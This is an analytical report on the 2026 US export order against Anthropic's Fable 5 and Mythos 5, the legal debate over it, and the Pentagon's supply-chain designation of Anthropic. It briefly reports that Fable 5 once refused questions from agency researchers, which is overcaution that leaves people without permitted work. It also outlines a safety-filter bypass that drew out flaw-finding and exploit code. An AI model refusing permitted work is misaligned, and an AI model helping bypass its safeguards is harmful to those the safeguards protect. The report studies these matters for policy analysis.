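Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. It sold Fable 5 to the public with filters against cyber misuse, and limited Mythos 5, which had fewer filters, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter, Anthropic would need an "individually-validated license" until further notice to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

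Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve a bank in Paris or a Canadian engineer at a hospital in Texas, and to let its own foreign employees use the models.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company did not cut off only foreigners. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Business customers made the problem harder. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that foreign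 employees can reach a model indirectly, through internal tools and automated agents. In those cases, Anthropic may see only the employer's account.

Anthropic obeyed the order that evening, shutting down both models and leaving its others, including Opus 4.8, running. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm. Anthropic disagreed with the order and called it a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day.

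Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for some users. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply the model without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Approval now depended on the employer, so there was no longer a need to check each user's nationality. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 institutions were approved, including major companies and government agencies. Organisations outside the annex still needed a licence, and Fable 5 stayed off sale. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Before 12 June, Anthropic had kept the list of Mythos users itself. Semafor also reported US concern that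 the company had given the model to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the letter tied the decision to three promises from Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane quotes the final paragraph, in which Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The firm notes that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

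Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials about serious bypasses of the safeguards and show them its threat reports before publication, and it offered staff and computing power for joint research. The company presented some of this as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, so not all of these commitments resulted from the order.

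Some Mythos users still lacked access after the controls ended. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored access only for the US organisations approved on 26 June and was still coordinating with the government about the rest of Glasswing, including its international partners. Those partners could not yet use the model, although a licence was no longer required.

### How serious was the bypass?

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and owns a stake in the company. According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw.

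Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argued the government's side, claiming that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and gave nobody an ability they could not get elsewhere. In its tests of other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

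The comparison is good evidence that this result was not dangerous, although Anthropic ran the tests and had a strong commercial interest in the outcome. It does not show how far a skilled attacker could have taken the same method. Anthropic replies that its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

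The government has published less. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that when lawmakers asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards in place before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the decision to shut down the model must have depended on more than how well its safeguards worked.

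Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The returned model is slightly more restrictive than the version sold in June, because the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and sends them to Opus 4.8 instead.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order's legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually puts controlled items on a list that exporters can check. It can also privately send a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, as Just Security explains. The letter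 takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk in the letter, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that he gave no details.

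Under a third rule, an export order can reach people who never leave the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats this as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, if an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a French colleague, the law treats the designs as exported to France.

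It is disputed whether any technology changes hands when someone uses a hosted model. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown found the opinions still on the bureau's website in June. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS distinguished in a 2016 rule between a release, which reveals the technology, and merely potential access to it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

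Congress seems to have doubted that BIS had this power. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein see the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm powers an agency already claims.

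The government could answer that a user may obtain the technology by distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak because of how the regulations treat ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code it can run. An expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, but giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release of the source code, the possibility of distillation should not make sharing a model's answers a release of the technology. BIS could reply that distilling a model is now easier than reconstructing a program.

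Rozenshtein considers two narrower theories. The first is that the government could control the models' weights, which fit the rules best because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave the supplier's servers, so this control would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, possibly including researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The second is that the government could control particular answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would not automatically justify banning every foreigner from asking for a recipe. The justification would depend on whether Anthropic's filters stop the dangerous answers, so the legal question returns to the dispute about the bypass. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter named the models, not any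 answers or any controlled items that the answers would help someone build.

The order was also broader than the military intelligence rule, one of the provisions behind it. That rule concerns particular countries, while the order required a licence for every foreigner, including citizens of allied states. Mayer Brown calls this "without precedent". The firm suggests that Commerce could instead have published a temporary control with technical parameters that applied to every developer. Harvard Law Review also considers US sanctions law, which already covers some cloud services for Russia. But Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

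Four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure. On 18 June they sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review, but argued that an "is informed" letter does not need one.

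Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to annul the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the order itself a week later, restoring customers' access to Fable 5.

### Testing agreements, trusted partners and Gold Eagle

The export order was the only time in 2026 that Washington took control of access to these models without the developer's consent. Its other steps were voluntary, at least formally. In May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then officials were already trying to influence who could use a model. Claims Journal (2026) reported on 5 May that the White House had opposed Anthropic's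 plan to widen access to Mythos.

On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and to choose those partners with officials. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

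The executive order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences for AI models, but the Commerce Department imposed one ten days later. The two do not formally conflict, because the disclaimer covers only the executive order's section on frontier models, and Lutnick relied on the 2018 act. In practice, the export order made it riskier to decline the voluntary arrangement. Kessler told lawmakers that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path laid out in the executive order.

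The executive order also instructed the Department of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to obtain for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This could help a small American hospital that would not meet a developer's own criteria for access.

The White House next asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Her source said that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed, and released GPT-5.6 to the group on 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the partial return of Mythos 5. It described the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", so it is unclear whether officials could remove a partner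 from the list. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company thought optimal. By August, GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's general model.

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House (2026) announced that the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon would run it. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces it to the June executive order. According to CyberScoop, the clearinghouse was already receiving reports at launch.

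That week CNBC, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Gold Eagle would have a much larger role as a central body with authority to decide which partners get new AI models (Quartz, 2026). A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves releases by private companies and described its engagement and testing as voluntary, according to Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*.

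The executive order's text supports the official on Gold Eagle itself, since it gives the clearinghouse tasks such as scanning for flaws and distributing patches. Developers and the government share the separate task of choosing trusted partners. But the denial is hard to reconcile with events two weeks earlier. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post Lutnick wrote after Commerce lifted the controls, which said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

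The administration finished its voluntary framework for covered models at the start of August and presented it to the industry on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the meeting. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that those attending agreed to the framework. The White House does not plan to publish it, but Axios obtained some of the contents and reported them in *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). During the 30-day review, companies would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, so no single office would control the review. Neither the threshold for a covered model nor the list of trusted partners is public.

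CNBC's sources were right that officials would help choose users, since the government and Anthropic now jointly review new applicants for the company's Specialized Access tier. But the public record shows this standing role only for that tier, not for every new model.

### The case for a veto and the objections

Even in its protest on 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued the same in an essay that month, provided that third-party assessment found unacceptable risks and that the law protected companies from political favouritism. The argument for this veto is that developers earn money from the models whose safety they judge. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting sales before safety, and even someone who doubts his account of the bypass can accept that a company should not have the final say on its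 own safeguards. The government may also have intelligence about attackers that it cannot share.

Speed is another advantage. A new regulation can take months, but Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people three days after its launch. An "is informed" letter let Commerce act the same day. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks claimed, waiting for public consultation would have been reckless. The disadvantage is that Commerce used the letter when the evidence was in dispute, without first having to show the evidence to anyone outside the government.

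Critics' most common objection is that there is no published test. The four lawmakers asked whether the ability that worried Commerce was unique to Anthropic's models, whether the department had evaluated other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access. Without those answers, a developer cannot tell before a launch whether its own product is at risk. Anthropic warned that government recalls over any narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases, and said that perfect resistance to bypasses does not appear possible.

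After the order, Anthropic began drafting a possible test with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same. A shared scale would give both sides a common basis for argument, though companies should not be the only ones to write a standard that governs their own products.

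Publishing the test's threshold might show hostile states which abilities worry the NSA most, and might tempt developers to tune a model to score just below it. These are reasons to keep the benchmark secret, but not the procedure. The government could keep its measurements classified and still publish who decides, how much notice a company gets, what evidence it may see and where it can appeal. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress will have to set standards and a defined process.

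The order also hurt allies. Foreign customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, and in the partial return of 26 June only US institutions got Mythos 5 back. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over access as a "kill switch", Sobhan reports. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, so an allied cyber agency cannot plan on having the next model when attackers get a comparable one. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence think tank RUSI expects such uncertainty to push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

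This also weakens the security argument. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as with goods that inspectors can trace by serial number. A hosted model has a chokepoint in the supplier's servers, and Anthropic's shutdown showed how effective it is. The objection is stronger for models that Washington cannot switch off. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit demonstration. In July its successor, Kimi K3, matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Sacks, who had defended the June order, now warned against controls on American models: "This is how you lose the AI race." A veto can still delay attackers when an American model is well ahead, but as the gap closes it harms defenders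 more and hinders attackers less.

The government also treated companies differently. Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request about a model that officials reportedly considered equally capable. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of the bypass, whereas OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 and agreed to limit it. But the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order publicly. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether the technical evidence or the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic counted for more. RUSI worries that a company negotiating alone has little power to refuse, and that a common standard would make it easier to resist political pressure. Smaller developers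 left out of the August meeting do not know the rules that their larger competitors have agreed to.

The European Union also claims a right to examine advanced models, but its rules are public. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models (Article 91) and get access to the models to evaluate them, either itself or through independent experts (Article 92). RUSI contrasts this published law with the American threshold, which is classified and lets officials see a model before anyone else. But the EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, and companies are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator.

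The right to evaluate a model does not guarantee access to it. The AI Office's power to do so took effect on 2 August 2026, after the export order had ended. Even if the office had been able to test Fable 5 in June and had found Amazon's bypass harmless, European hospitals and banks would still have had to wait for the US government to lift Lutnick's order.

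## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a military that depends on a few suppliers

The US government both regulates AI companies and buys from them, and they can attach conditions to what they sell. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to remove the conditions on its use of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic insisted on keeping two. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of military contracts, and the two sides have been in court since March.

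### The two uses that Anthropic excluded

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, sets out the history. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users got Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Their usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with a model, was looser than the public's and allowed offensive cyber operations. But it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning roughly weapons that kill without a person making the decision.

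In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

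Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He was also concerned that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A programme could therefore be lawful and still do what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

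Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The judge later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

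Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation.

### How a usage policy binds a military

Anthropic enforces its rules on ordinary customers with filters and account closures, but it could use neither here. Its part in deployment ended once it had provided the model to the department or a main defence contractor. After that, it could not see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The court therefore described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit".

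Even with nobody monitoring its use, the department was still bound by the contract's conditions on using Claude, and breaking them would have given Anthropic grounds to sue or end the arrangement. Anthropic could also decline to provide the next model. Claude models are not updated as ordinary software is, so the department gets an improvement only when Anthropic trains a replacement. Anthropic therefore had almost no power to cut off the model already in use, but a great deal of power to withhold future ones.

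Any refusals Anthropic has trained into a model also remain after delivery. The department can look for them when it and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

### What the designation does

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global computer industry had left military systems open to attack. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both let the department keep a supplier's products out of certain contracts, even when another contractor does the buying. The government normally reserves such authority for foreign adversaries, according to *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Tsiporah Fried writes in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute think tank, that the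 government had never applied the designation to an American company.

Hegseth's announcement went further than either law. He wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a cloud company with an Army contract from hosting Claude for a hospital. The government later conceded that it had no legal basis for this ban. The designation covers only work for the department, so an aircraft maker may still use Claude to design civilian jets.

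### Two courts reach opposite results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one against each designation. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction blocking Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law until the court decides the case. Lin did not order the department to use Claude and left it free to change suppliers by lawful means.

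The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court refused to suspend the FASCSA designation but did not decide whether it was legal. The judges acknowledged that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they gave more weight to the military's interest in not having to keep an unwanted supplier during the war with Iran.

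Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had not given it a chance to respond first. She also held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The department's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who called Anthropic hostile. The evidence also included an email he sent the company two days after the date on the memo, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

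On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The 2010 law refers to what "an adversary" may do, but FASCSA refers to "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority concluded that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read FASCSA as requiring malicious intent. She had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of such intent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

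The difference in wording explains much of the split, but the courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The appeals court found no causal connection and attributed the actions to the failed negotiations.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
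| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, 2–1 (25 September) |
| Was Anthropic punished for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also help Anthropic's chances.

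For now, the department can order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from its work. Contractors need not act until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. The department's own deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic was 30 September.

### What each side could do to the other

The department's measures could drive away Anthropic's customers. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had asked the company what the measures meant for them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

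Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, and its figures cannot yet be tested because Lin's injunction has blocked the broadest measures since March. The D.C. Circuit noted that Amodei had said the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and that Anthropic's app had become more popular during the dispute. In November Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The FASCSA designation alone has evidently not crippled the company, though contractors may still avoid Anthropic.

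Anthropic could do less damage in the short run. It could refuse to sign a new contract, but Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier. The Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By 20 November, Michael was telling CNBC the department did not use Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain.

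The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos in April, according to news reports that Lin cited, while the department was defending the designation in court. On 24 June, during the export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the agency's staff could no longer use the model. The Pentagon had feared this kind of sudden loss of an AI capability, but the White House's limits caused it, not a refusal by Anthropic to serve the agency.

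### May a supplier refuse its own government?

The department argues that a supplier able to withdraw in a crisis is an operational risk, whatever its motives. Fried gives three reasons. First, terms such as "autonomous weapon" are vague, and deciding what they cover is a political and legal judgment that democracies leave to legislatures, courts and commanders. Second, if every company sets its own limits, an operation may comply with one supplier's policy and break another's. Third, once armed forces rely on a model, a supplier that can suspend it has leverage over the state. Joel Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

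As an example, Michael declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but no commander could accept having to make that call during an attack, even if the company meant well.

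The rest of the department's evidence is weaker. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms. The agency appears to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Lin's account of a disputed operation also differs from the court's. She found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to using Claude there.

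The government also gave up its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and now argues that the company might secretly alter a future version. Lin answered that many defence software vendors could do the same, and that the department tests each version and decides when to install it. Testing cannot rule out every hidden behaviour, but that risk applies to all closed models, not just Anthropic's.

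Amodei wrote that Anthropic based the limits on its understanding of how its models fail and was not trying to second-guess the military. Publicly, he accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. On this view, a company that believes its product will kill the wrong people may decline to sell it for killing, even if the buyer's lawyers approve.

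Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling lets the Pentagon punish US companies for refusing its demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning would apply to a logistics firm that refuses to send its staff into a war zone without protection.

Anthropic's main difficulty is that nobody elected it. Surveillance of citizens is a question for Congress, and a private ban lasts only as long as the company's management wants it to. Fried reports that Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, made a similar point at the Vatican in May, arguing that developers alone cannot set the ethical limits of their systems because competition and money influence them. But without a law on AI surveillance or Anthropic's ban, the department would have decided for itself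 what was lawful.

Anthropic may decline a contract, and the department may buy from someone else, which Lin said nobody disputed. Neither freedom justifies banning Anthropic from other companies' work. The department could have asked for a narrower protection, such as a guarantee that it could keep using a delivered model for a fixed period after any dispute. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not mention any.

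### Eight suppliers, but one or two with the capability

The department now has agreements with seven other AI companies for its classified networks, which seems to support Hegseth's remark about having many other vendors. Several companies' models are probably good enough for work such as summarising reports or drafting documents, so if one company objects to a use, the department can give the work to another. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time the department broke with Anthropic.

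The agreements also save time. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, and the department allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. A second supplier is useful in a crisis only if it is already approved and connected. With seven others on the classified networks, a sudden refusal by any one of them disrupts ordinary work much less.

Finding unknown software flaws is different, because no other company had publicly offered a model comparable to Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April. On 14 April, less than seven weeks after Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the White House budget office told Cabinet departments that it was preparing safeguards so they could start using Mythos. The Treasury wanted it too, though its secretary had announced in March that the department was ending all use of Anthropic products. Lin's injunction had made this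 legally possible but did not require anyone to ask for the model. In May even Michael described Mythos as "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker.

By late June the government had a second supplier in OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 was reportedly as capable. That improved the government's position, but less than the number of agreements suggests. Losing one of eight interchangeable suppliers would leave seven, but if only two have the necessary capability, losing one leaves a single supplier that can insist on its own terms. That supplier may also hold back a model for reasons unrelated to any dispute, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in August. A low HHI for all military AI contracts could hide this dependence because it would include companies that lack the necessary capability.

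Adding suppliers also helps the Pentagon less if they would refuse the same things. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, so their employers may not agree, but the companies with the best models need those employees. American suppliers are also all subject to the same government. The White House imposed the limits that made parts of the NSA lose access to Mythos 5, and it could restrict OpenAI's models too.

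If only one company has a capability, the government can still try to compel that company to provide it, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. That might secure an existing model. It would be much harder to force researchers to build a better one, and the department would need their cooperation again as soon as the existing model fell behind.

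## Cloud companies, resellers and shareholders: control between the developer and the user

The Pentagon got Claude through other companies' platforms, and many ordinary customers also buy access to models from companies that did not develop them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models through their cloud services and are also large shareholders in developers, Amazon and Google in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. In 2026 these companies got most of their power over access from the machines they ran and the contracts they had signed, and little of it from their shares.

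### Shares and votes in Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's application to list its shares shows that Amazon would hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At the planned share price, the two stakes together would be worth between $260 billion and $290 billion. Both companies hold Class N shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as belonging mainly to strategic business partners. These shares carry the same economic rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, but no vote unless the law requires one. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally turn into voting shares.

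Amazon made much of its investment in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Converting all of them would have raised its stake to 23.8%, but an ownership cap prevents this, and Amazon chose not to waive it. Google's stake is also capped, which Fortune (2026) traced to court documents in June. Neither cap affects who runs Anthropic, because more Class N shares would not bring any votes.

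Formal control of Anthropic is split between its founders and a trust. The seven founders own a company, Founder LLC, whose single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Each founder still with Anthropic has one vote on how the LLC votes that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its Class T share lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, and the founders' votes decide the remaining seats.

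The trust therefore looks like the stronger of the two, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. He expects the trust to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. If he is right, the founders and employees would settle a dispute over whether to sell a model like Mythos, and neither Amazon nor Google would have a vote.

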